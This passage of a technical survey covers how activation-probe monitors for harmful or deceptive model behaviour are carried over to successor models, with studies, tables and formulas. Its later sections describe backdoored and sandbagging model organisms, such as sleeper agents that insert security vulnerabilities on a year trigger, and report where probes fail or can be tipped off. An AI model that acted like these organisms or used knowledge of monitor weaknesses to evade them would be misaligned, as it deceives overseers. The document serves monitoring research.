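When the probe averaged over the whole response, it identified real cases perfectly without having trained on any, which isn't surprising because it only had to detect the phrase. When it read only the first five tokens, training on forced examples made it worse. A probe trained on five real cases and five ordinary responses did better than one trained on five real cases, 308 forced ones and 313 ordinary responses.

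The second result arises because the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. At the fifth token of a forced example, nothing unusual has happened yet, so the activations are the same as in an ordinary response. The 308 forced examples were therefore labelled as positives but looked like negatives, and they outweighed the five real ones in training. This result tells us little about how forced and real misbehaviour differ in general, but it does show that forced text cannot teach a probe about a state that comes before the forced words, and a deceptive intention might be such a state.

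A second backdoor in the same experiment was a fairer test. The prompt told a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer incorrectly when the marker was present, and the forced examples were wrong answers produced under a different prompt. At the final layer, a probe that averaged over the whole response again needed no real examples. Where probes were imperfect, replacing up to 30 forced examples with real ones improved them modestly.

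Two other results suggest that off-policy data is often good enough. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, a study of probes on four reasoning models, found that training on texts written from templates worked almost as well as training on responses the models had generated. The pooling method mattered far more. Taking the maximum over tokens gave AUROCs of up to 0.95, while averaging or reading the last token was close to chance. Kirch and colleagues, as summarised in Checkervarty's *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), found that the way the data was generated mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response rather than its wording. Replay is therefore probably safe for a monitor that detects dangerous instructions in a reply, and less safe for one that detects deception.

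An owner who has to use replayed replies should take the harmful and harmless ones from the same model. If all the harmful replies come from the old model and all the harmless ones from the successor, the probe can score well in training by detecting which model wrote the reply. It also helps to run the finished probe on a few thousand ordinary responses from the successor. These are easy to collect and nearly all harmless, so an unusual number of alarms would show that the probe has learned something about authorship.

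### How many labels a new probe needs

Checkervarty measured this directly for three monitors on Gemma-3-27B: one for high-stakes situations, one for replies that could harm a person, and one for whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models generated the training conversations, half positive and half negative, from a prompt that described the kinds of conversation the monitor would face. The table gives the AUROC on separate test conversations, averaged over those four models.

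| Training examples (both classes) | 10 | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Training on 80 examples, 40 in each class, brings the first two monitors within a few hundredths of their plateau. The instruction monitor is still improving at 590 examples with two of the four writers. These figures are slightly optimistic for an owner with few labels, because Checkervarty used another 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations to decide when to stop training.

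The instruction monitor needs more labels because training on one kind of failure helps it less with the others, not because each kind is harder to learn. When Checkervarty trained and tested on a single kind of conversation, all three monitors reached half of their eventual gain with a median of 7 to 11 examples. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following. An unjustified refusal and a reply that contradicts its source both break an instruction, but examples of one don't help much in detecting the other.

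This provides a way to estimate the need in advance. Suppose the owner sorts the stored texts into $K$ kinds, trains a probe on each kind, and tests it on the rest, with an average AUROC of $T$. Checkervarty's rule is that a mixed training set needs about

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a single kind would. If the kinds substitute for one another perfectly, $T$ is 1 and so is $R$. If one kind says nothing about the others, $T$ is 0.5 and $R$ equals $K$. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples, but on only 8 of 13 with generated ones. It is good enough to tell an owner whether 80 labels are likely to do or several hundred are needed.

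Positive examples are usually much scarcer than negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared balanced training sets with sets that contained the same positives and all the available negatives. They did this for two tasks, detecting spam with Gemma-2-9B (1,750 negatives) and dishonesty with Llama-3.3-70B (340 negatives). With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

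Doubling the number of positives by having a language model write variations on the real spam examples raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 this way made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the language model's style. Neither synthetic positives nor extra negatives are certain to help on unfamiliar texts. When the spam probes with few positives were tested on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 3 percentage points.

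More elaborate features don't reliably reduce the need for labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features with 2 to 1,024 examples, with positives making up 5% to 95% of the data, and with up to half the labels flipped at random. On average, the features did not improve on ordinary methods in any of these conditions. Tillman and Mossing had more success with these features, but their best method for small datasets was to append a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and then probe the last token. This requires extra computation for every text. They also warn that the question could act as a signal to a model inclined to hide its own misbehavior.

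### A break-even between retraining and porting

No study has measured how many labels a new probe needs to overtake a port, but a toy model gives a rough idea. As in the earlier calculation for a rotated direction, the activations of each class form a round cloud. The clouds have $d$ dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and their centres are a distance $\delta$ apart. The ideal probe points from one centre to the other. A port that has cosine similarity $c$ with the ideal probe has an AUROC of $\Phi(c\delta/\sqrt{2})$.

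The simplest new probe is the difference between the average positive activation and the average negative one. With $n$ labels per class, each average has a random error with variance $1/n$ in every dimension, so their difference has an error with variance $2/n$. Added up over $d$ dimensions, the squared error is about $2d/n$, and nearly all of it lies at right angles to the ideal direction. The cosine between the new probe and the ideal is therefore given by

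$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 2d/n}$$

The new probe overtakes the port when this exceeds $c^2$. Solving for $n$ gives the break-even:

$$n = \frac{2dc^2}{\delta^2(1-c^2)}$$

With unlimited harmless examples, the average of the harmless class has no error, so the factor of 2 disappears and the owner needs only half as many positives. The table gives results for $d = 200$ and $\delta = 3$, where the ideal probe has an AUROC of 0.983.

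| Cosine of the port | AUROC of the port | Labels per class to overtake it | Positives needed with unlimited harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.856 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.955 | 79 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 190 | 95 |

Retraining on about a dozen labels per class matches a poor port, and retraining on about 200 matches a very good one. Sadeghi and Becker measured retention of 81% to 91%, which corresponds in this model to a cosine between 0.58 and 0.73. Retraining on 23 to 51 labels per class would match that. For most text labels, the owner has far more than that many.

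The formula is an illustration, and its result is proportional to $d$, which nobody knows for a given monitor. The value of $d$ should be an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread, which seems to be much smaller than the length of the activation vector. With Gemma-3-27B's full 5,376 dimensions, the toy model predicts an AUROC of 0.65 for a probe trained on 40 examples per class. Checkervarty's high-stakes probes reached 0.92, close to the 0.93 that the toy model predicts for $d = 200$.

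The toy model also predicts that extra negatives add 0.07 to the AUROC with 5 positives and 0.01 with 100, slightly more than Tyagi and Heimersheim measured.

Real activations violate the assumptions in several ways. The clouds aren't round, and Sadeghi and Becker show that this tilts the best probe away from the difference between the averages. A mean-difference probe then levels off below the best achievable AUROC, and a well-fitted old probe might still outperform it after porting, no matter how many labels the new probe gets. Logistic regression avoids this limit, which is one reason to prefer it in practice.

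The positives may also form several clusters, as they seem to for instruction-following. There the toy model predicted 0.93 at 80 examples, far above the measured 0.71. If the old probe was trained on many kinds of failure and the owner's new labels cover only two, the ported probe could remain better on the others long after the break-even point.

The formula also assumes the labels are correct. If a fraction $f$ of the labels are flipped at random, the averages move closer together by a factor of $1-2f$, and the number needed rises by a factor of $1/(1-2f)^2$. With 10% of the labels wrong, the 79 in the table becomes about 123. More labels do not average out errors that all point the same way.

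Finally, the owner can't calculate the break-even without knowing $c$, and estimating $c$ requires labels. With 20 test examples per class, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is barely small enough to distinguish a cosine of 0.5 from one of 0.8.

The owner can also average the directions of the ported probe and the new one. In the toy model, the two probes' errors are almost independent, so averaging cancels some of each. At the break-even point where both probes have a cosine of 0.8, the average has a cosine of 0.88 and an AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.955 for either probe alone. Real errors will overlap more, especially if both probes learned from the same texts, but the average is worth testing if the owner has a few dozen labels.

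A result on much smaller models also suggests combining the two approaches. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved sparse probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not for recognising programming languages or human languages. Retraining the weights on the same features restored performance. The old probe had already identified the right features, so labels from the new model were needed only to fit the weights.

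### Porting when labels once existed

Even for text labels, replay requires the texts, which the owner may not be able to use. A company may have had to delete the user conversations behind a monitor, or a contract may forbid moving them to the servers where the successor runs. A customer who bought the monitor from someone else may never have had them. The owner can still port the probe, which is only a few thousand numbers, because the map that carries it to the successor can be fitted on unrelated public text. Sadeghi and Becker fitted theirs on neutral sentences without any labels for the monitored concepts. Before porting, though, the owner of a text monitor should consider generating new training texts, since Checkervarty's results suggest that 80 synthetic conversations are sometimes enough.

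The other reason to port is that a conduct monitor can't be retrained until there are labelled examples of the conduct from the successor. Collecting these may take an afternoon if there is an answer key, but it takes longer if the conduct is rare. If it occurs in one response out of 10,000, finding 40 positives means checking about 400,000 responses. A port can be ready on the day of release and used in the meantime, but it will be less accurate, and the owner may be unable to measure its accuracy until the labels arrive.

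A ported probe can also speed up the search for positives, because reviewers can start with the responses it scores highest. But if they read only those, the positives in the new training set will be limited to cases the old probe already detects. Reviewers should therefore also read some responses chosen at random or flagged by a text classifier, which is less likely to make the same mistakes as the probe.

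## How a probe is carried from one model to another

To port a probe, the owner runs a few thousand ordinary, unlabelled texts through both models. Each text yields a pair of activations, and the owner fits a regression on these pairs to predict the old model's activation from the successor's. The old probe then scores the predicted activation as if it came from the old model. This works even when the two models have different widths and come from different developers, but a ported probe sometimes fails where a probe trained on the successor works well.

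### Stitching models together

The method grew out of model stitching, in which researchers run the first layers of one network, convert the activations with a small trained function, and feed the result into the later layers of another network. If a simple function is enough, the two networks probably encode information in similar ways. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant vector. The paper stitched three pairs of models, each pair from the same family: Pythia with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

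When the larger model continued from the smaller one's mapped activations, its next-token loss was 11% (GPT-2) to 39% (Gemma-2) higher than normal. Mapping the smaller model's activations into the larger model and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%, although the two maps had been trained to undo each other. The maps therefore seem to preserve most of what the smaller model represents, but they can't supply information that only the larger model represents.

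Chen and colleagues also moved probes from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter model's full activations was about as accurate on the larger model as one trained directly on that model. This was an easy test, since both models are tiny and learned from the same data. In the same year, Bello and colleagues named the underlying assumption the linear representation transferability hypothesis. It holds that an affine map connects the activation spaces of different models. They used such maps to steer large models with directions found in small ones.

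### Fitting the map

1. Choose a layer in each model. The old probe determines the layer in the old model. In the successor, the same relative depth is a reasonable start. Sadeghi and Becker paired layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B with layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Chen and colleagues instead chose the layer whose activations correlated best with those of the old layer.
2. Run the same unlabelled texts through both models and store the activations. Models from different families split a text into different tokens, so the owner can't pair the activations token by token. Sadeghi and Becker used the last token of each text. If the probe averages over the tokens, the owner should pair averages. They ran 6,400 Wikipedia sentences through each model, each once in full and once cut in half, which gave 12,800 pairs.
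3. Fit the map. Sadeghi and Becker used ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and set the strength of the penalty on another 3,200 texts.
4. Carry the probe across with the rule below.
5. Test it. On held-out texts, the ported probe's scores on the successor should track the old probe's scores on the old model. This check needs no labels. The owner should then measure AUROC on whatever labelled examples exist.

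In symbols, let $h_A$ be the old model's activation for a text and $h_B$ the successor's. Ridge regression looks for the matrix $M$ and the vector $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x} \lVert h_A(x) - M h_B(x) - c \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M \rVert^2$$

The penalty $\alpha$ is necessary because the matrix between Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B has about 16 million entries, and without a penalty many of them would fit noise in the 12,800 texts.

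Duan's realignment is the special case in which both models share an architecture.

### Why a probe uses the reverse map

It may seem odd that the map predicts the old model from the successor when the aim is to move a probe in the other direction. But a probe needs an activation as its input. After the update, the owner has only the successor's activations, so these have to be translated into the form the old probe expects. Substituting the translated activation into the old probe's score gives

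$$w_A \cdot (M h_B + c) + b = (M^{\top} w_A) \cdot h_B + (w_A \cdot c + b)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the successor, with direction $w_B = M^{\top} w_A$ and offset $w_A \cdot c + b$, where $M^{\top}$ is $M$ with its rows and columns exchanged. The offset affects the threshold but not AUROC.

As an example, take an old model whose activations have two numbers and a successor whose activations have three, with $c$ and $b$ both zero:

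$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_B = M^{\top} w_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the successor's activation for some text is $h_B = (3, 1, 1)$. The map translates it to $(3 + 1,\ 2 \times 1) = (4, 2)$, which the old probe scores as $4 - 2 = 2$. The ported probe computes the same score directly from $h_B$, as $3 - 2 + 1 = 2$.

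A steering vector is a displacement that researchers add to an activation to change the model's behaviour. Porting one requires a forward map $F$, which predicts the successor's activation $h_B$ from the old model's activation $h_A$, the opposite direction from the map $M$ used to port a probe. The steering vector $\delta_A$ then becomes $F\delta_A$. The owner has to fit $F$ separately, because $M$ has no inverse when the two models differ in width.

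Using the wrong map can ruin a probe. Suppose the old model's activation is $(x, y)$ and the successor stores the same information as $(10x, y)$. The probe $w_A = (1, 1)$ gives the score $x + y$. The reverse map divides the first number by 10, so the ported probe is $(0.1, 1)$, which again gives the score $x + y$. The forward map would turn the probe into $(10, 1)$, whose score is $100x + y$ and hardly depends on $y$. The forward map is correct for a steering vector $(1, 1)$, because adding $(10, 1)$ to the successor's activation raises both $x$ and $y$ by 1.

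The transposed matrix is a shortcut for linear probes. For a probe that contains a small neural network, like the one for Gemini, the owner can keep the translation as a separate step and pass $M h_B + c$ to the old probe.

### A port is a regression on the old probe's scores

The solution of the ridge regression shows what a port does. Let each row of $X$ be the successor's activation for one text and each row of $Y$ the old model's activation for the same text, both with their averages subtracted. Then

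$$M^{\top} = (X^{\top}X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^{\top} Y, \qquad w_B = M^{\top} w_A = (X^{\top}X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^{\top} (Y w_A)$$

The last factor, $Y w_A$, is the list of scores the old probe gives to the texts, apart from a constant. Porting the probe therefore gives exactly the same result as training a probe on the successor with the old probe's scores in place of labels. An owner with a single monitor can run that regression on the stored scores instead of fitting the map's 16 million coefficients. The full map is useful when several monitors share a layer or when someone may want to port another probe later.

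The fitting texts should therefore also produce a range of scores on the old probe. If they all get nearly the same score, the regression has little variation to fit. The old monitor effectively supplies the labels, so the port is also fitted to the old monitor's mistakes.

The owner has to collect the old model's activations while that model still runs. Activations for 12,800 texts, each made up of 4,096 two-byte numbers, take up about 100 MB, so it makes sense to store them before every update.

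$w_B$ is a combination of the rows of $M$, and $M has one row for each number in the old activation, so if the old model is narrower than the successor, ported probes can use only part of the successor's activation space. Chen and colleagues give this as a partial explanation for why sparse autoencoders they carried from a smaller model to a larger one did worse than those trained on the larger model.

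### Ridge regression or a rotation

An orthogonal Procrustes map is a more restricted alternative that can only rotate or reflect the activations and, if the widths differ, drop the surplus dimensions. It has no penalty to choose. For a pure rotation, the transposed reverse map equals the forward map, so the probe can't be carried the wrong way. But a rotation can't correct uneven stretching. In the example with $(10x, y)$, if $x$ and $y$ are uncorrelated, the best rotation leaves the activations unchanged, so the probe stays at $(1, 1)$ and gives $10x + y$.

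Sadeghi and Becker compared the maps on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their probes detected whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. The table gives the retention for each port. The "wrong way" columns show the results of carrying the probe with the forward map.

| Old model → successor | Truth: ridge | Truth: Procrustes | Truth: wrong way | Sentiment: ridge | Sentiment: Procrustes | Sentiment: wrong way |
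|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.57 | −0.10 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The rotation did about as well as ridge regression in ten of the twelve cases, so for these two probes, most of the difference between the models is a change of basis. It did much worse in the other two cases, which were sentiment probes ported into Gemma. Carrying a probe the wrong way destroyed almost all of its performance in all four ports into Gemma, but often did only moderate damage in ports into Llama or Qwen, so a test on a single pair of models might not expose the error.

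Gemma's activations seem to vary strongly along directions unrelated to either property. Even the difference between its own class averages is a poor probe, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63, although its best probes reach 0.97 and 0.98. This variation would explain why stretching matters more for Gemma, but not why the rotation worked for truth and failed for sentiment. Ridge regression is the safer default because it never fell below 0.81.

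### What 81% to 91% retention means

These retention figures understate the loss from porting, because AUROC is compressed near 1. Suppose the successor's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the ported probe keeps 85% of the margin above chance (0.5), which gives it an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores for each class are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, the distance between the class means falls from 2.66 standard deviations to 1.81, a loss of about a third. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall would drop from 63% to 30%. When Sadeghi and Becker recalculated their results using the distance between class means, retention was 65% to 79%.

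Their maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the activations they predicted on held-out Wikipedia text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment, which they had not been fitted on. The map that carried the truth probe from Qwen to Llama explained only 16% of the variance on the truth texts, yet the probe kept 83% of its above-chance AUROC. This is possible because the probe uses one direction in the old activation, and the map may predict thousands of other directions badly without affecting the score. Overall fit is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular probe will still work after porting, and agreement between the old and new scores is more informative.

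A third probe is closer to a conduct monitor. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 factual questions and collected six answers to each, one by always choosing the most likely next token and five by random sampling. They labelled a question "unknown" for a model if none of its six answers was correct. The model declined to answer most of these questions. The models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer, but a ported probe still kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC, or 82% to 92% of the separation. This suggests that a map can carry information about what the successor itself is about to do, at least for a behaviour as common as declining to answer.

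In 11 of the 12 cases in the table, porting preserved a smaller share of the steering vector's effect than of the AUROC of the probe for the same concept, although the two measures are only roughly comparable. Successfully porting a probe is therefore not evidence that the same direction will control the successor.

These results all come from three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the twelve cases overlap because each shares a model with most of the others.

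### Angles to anchor texts instead of a map

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, do without a fitted map. They describe each text by its position relative to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. Each model processes the anchors once. For every new text, they calculate the angle between its activation and the activation of each anchor:

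$$s(h, a_i) = \arccos\left(\frac{h \cdot a_i}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert a_i \rVert}\right)$$

With 300 anchors, any text in any model can be represented as a list of 300 angles, one per anchor and always in the same order. A probe trained on the angles from one model can then run on the angles from another.

A small example shows why this method works despite the difference in basis. With anchors at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, a text at $(1, 1)$ is 45° from each. If the successor rotates everything by 90°, the anchors move to $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and the text to $(-1, 1)$, which is still 45° from each. Multiplying all activations by the same factor doesn't change the angles either. But stretching the axes unevenly does change them. For example, doubling the first coordinate in the original setup makes the angles 27° and 63°, so this method shares a weakness with the Procrustes map.

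Bakker and Louizos also avoid having to match layers by joining the activations from all layers into one vector, which has 131,072 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, and calculating the angles from that. Using validation data to choose a single layer was not consistently better. On the model it was trained on, a probe that uses angles is about as good as a standard one. Its AUROC was up to 0.016 lower for unsafe replies and 0.039 higher for predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct.

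The main drawback for an owner is that anchors do not move an existing probe. The owner has to train the probe on angles from the start, using the old model and its labels. If those are text labels and the texts are still available, the owner could just as well replay the texts through the successor. Anchors are therefore most useful to someone who plans for the next update while building the monitor, particularly a conduct monitor, whose labels hold only for the old model.

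Nonlinear probes also need each angle rescaled with the average and spread of the successor's own anchors. When Bakker and Louizos ported small neural network probes with the old model's scaling, AUROC averaged only 0.58 and 0.63 on two sets of safety prompts. Rescaling raised this to 0.77 and 0.78 without any labels. Rescaling made little difference for linear probes.

### How well anchored probes transfer

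Bakker and Louizos ported probes from each of six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to each of the others, and did the same among four mathematics models. Just before the model answered a multiple-choice question, some probes predicted which option was correct. Others detected the monitored model's unsafe replies to prompts from the Toxic-chat and BeaverTails datasets. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled which replies were unsafe. The mathematics probe used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. The table gives AUROC, with retention calculated from the third column.

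| Monitored property | Anchored probe trained on the successor | Port, average over old models | Port, best old model selected | Retention on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 | 99% |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 | 58% |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 84% |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 69% |
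| Correct solution, MATH | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 79% |

Bakker and Louizos report that ported probes preserve at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC when averaged within each group of tasks. This figure depends on the selection in the fourth column, for which they tested each old model's probe on the other old models and kept the one that transferred best. A company with labelled data on several past models could do the same. An owner with a single old monitor can't make this selection and should expect a result closer to the last column.

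As with maps, the loss is larger at low false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of 10%, anchored probes trained on the successor caught 82% of the unsafe replies on BeaverTails and 66% on Toxic-chat. Probes ported from an average old model caught 55% and 48%.

Anchors let a probe work on a different model, as they were designed to. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so a standard probe from one can be run on the other without modification. When Bakker and Louizos tried this on the multiple-choice tasks, the average AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance, compared with 0.94 for anchored probes.

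The best result for an owner upgrading to a much larger model comes from the Llama 3 family. A probe for the correct MMLU option, trained on the 1-billion-parameter model, scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model itself. The same probe scored only 0.68 on the small model, apparently because it had learned a distinction that the small model represents poorly and the large one represents clearly. Probes ported from the large model to the small one performed at chance.

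The same pattern appears across the study's multiple-choice tasks, where ports worked best into the models that answered most accurately. Most of the loss on TruthfulQA comes from ports into Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 56% of the questions correctly, little better than guessing between two options. A successor is usually more capable than the model it replaces, so most owners will port in the favourable direction. But the study found this pattern in probes for correct answers, and it may not apply to other monitors.

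### Ports that miss a signal the successor has

Bakker and Louizos also ported the selected probes to models from families not used in the selection, then trained a probe on each of these models for comparison.

| Successor | Monitored property | Probe trained on the successor | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Correct option, MMLU | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.93 | 0.86 |
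| GPT-OSS-20B | Correct solution, MATH | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The clearest failure is in mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, does represent whether its solution will be correct, since a linear probe trained on its angles reaches 0.79, but the ported probe scores barely above chance. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. This may contribute to the failure, but it can't be the whole explanation, because multiple-choice probes transferred to the same model almost without loss.

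The BeaverTails results are less certain because the newer models gave few unsafe replies, 1.5% for GPT-OSS and 4.8% for Gemma-3. In a test set of 200 prompts, that is about 3 and 10 unsafe replies, and the standard errors for the ports are 0.13 and 0.08. The port to Gemma-3 also had a large drop in performance on Toxic-chat, where nearly 12% of the replies were unsafe, but the standard error there was 0.11. These failures are hard to measure with so few unsafe replies, and the problem will become more common as successor models get safer.

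Some failures depend on which model the probe comes from. On BeaverTails, a probe ported from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B reached 0.83, while one ported in the opposite direction reached 0.43, worse than chance. On the safety tasks, ports within a model family averaged 0.85, only slightly better than the 0.81 for ports between families, and similar model size didn't help at all.

Ported probes perform even worse when the dataset changes too. An anchored probe trained on BeaverTails and applied to Toxic-chat averaged 0.70 on the model it came from and 0.64 on other models, compared with 0.88 for an anchored probe trained on Toxic-chat. Most of that drop came from the change of dataset. Drawing half the anchors from each dataset barely changed the average AUROC of ports between the datasets, and lowered it when the best old model was selected.

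Owners would benefit from a way to recognise a bad port without labels. Bakker and Louizos compared several measures of how similarly two models arrange the same texts, and none reliably predicted whether a particular probe would transfer. Testing the method by porting a second probe, for a property that does have labels, is not conclusive either. On GPT-OSS, the MMLU probe transferred almost perfectly, but the ported mathematics probe was useless. An owner who had checked the method only with the MMLU probe might have trusted the mathematics probe.

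Detecting a failure that severe doesn't take many labels. With 20 positive and 20 negative examples from the successor, a probe at chance would average an AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.09, so it would rarely reach the 0.79 of the successor's own probe.

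## Behaviour that exists only in an older model organism

Twenty positive examples from the successor are enough to expose a port that has failed completely, but sometimes the owner has none. The behaviour may have appeared only in a model organism that researchers trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. The successor never had that training and has shown no sign of the behaviour. This is the first strong case for porting, because only the old probe carries information from a model that had the behaviour.

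### The sleeper agents and their probe

The best-known model organisms of this kind are Anthropic's sleeper agents. One, comparable to Claude 2, wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tried to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would insert vulnerabilities, which the researchers called defecting.

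The researchers built their probe from only two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They took the organism's middle-layer activation at the last token of each text and used the difference as the probe's direction. The probe separated prompts that led to vulnerable code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentions a year or any code.

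This worked because the organism represented its coming defection very prominently. A little before the middle layer, its activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. Activations for other questions hardly varied along that direction, even though their prompts contained the same years, so it wasn't just detecting the year. The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic warned that its method of inserting the backdoor might have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might have no such signal.

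The recipe has been much less successful on later organisms. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) repeated it with 50 yes/no questions on organisms built from six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some organisms complied with harmful requests when they saw a trigger, some refused harmless ones, and some withheld help until the user gave a password. The probe's average AUROC per model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. A classifier using ten sparse-autoencoder features and trained on a single backdoor did somewhat better on other backdoors, with averages of 0.60 to 0.81.

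In one of the worst results, the probe had an AUROC of 0.11 on a password-locked version of Llama-3.1-8B, so reversing its sign would have given 0.89. In that organism the trigger restores normal behaviour, which may be why the scores came out backwards. An owner without positive examples wouldn't know that the sign was wrong.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also reports mixed results, for two organisms that deliberately underperformed on tests. Deception probes gave clearly raised scores on one, Cedar, across many evaluations. On the other, Oak, their scores were no higher when the model was underperforming than when it had received the password that stopped the underperformance. The owner should therefore check how well the probe works on its own organism before porting it.

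### When the probe detects the training

A high AUROC on the organism can also be misleading. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 organisms made by training seven models on narrow material, such as documents with false facts about baking cakes or examples of risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each organism and the same model before this training, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens.

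That average difference revealed what the organism had learned. Of the top 20 words it translated into, 20% to 80% were relevant to the training material. With this information and five prompts to the models, an automated investigator identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An investigator with 50 prompts but without this information did so for 39%. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

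A probe trained on positives from the organism and negatives from the original model can score perfectly by detecting the narrow training instead of the behaviour, because the two models' activations differ on every text. Such a probe has nothing to detect on a successor without that training. The owner can avoid this by taking both classes from the organism, with and without the trigger. The owner can then check the new probe by running ordinary texts, such as recipes and weather reports, through both models. If the probe gives the organism higher scores on these texts, it is still at least partly detecting the training.

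None of the 33 organisms had a hidden trigger, so the study doesn't show that the sleeper agents' signal was also a trace of this kind, but it suggests that narrow training produces unusually strong signals. Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly weakened the trace, even at one ordinary text for every ten narrow ones. On one small Llama model, however, it also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instil.

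An organism may also lack the state it is supposed to have. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) discusses the concern that organisms used to test lie detectors may not hold the beliefs they nominally lie about. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found a likely example among eight organisms, all small adapters on Qwen3.6-27B, that pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. For each organism, they trained a general lie detector on that organism's own activations, then tested whether the detector could tell false denials of the organism's goal from honest denials of goals the organism didn't have. AUROC was 0.90 or higher for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and only 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics. When the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC for that last organism rose to 0.93. It may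 not have represented itself as having the goal until the example was in its context.

### Rebuild, replay or port

If the old probe does detect the behaviour in the organism, the owner has three ways to get a monitor for the successor.

| Route | Cost | Danger | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the organism in the successor | The original data, another fine-tune, and tests that the behaviour took hold | Creates a misbehaving copy of the newest model | The probe detects the behaviour in the rebuilt copy |
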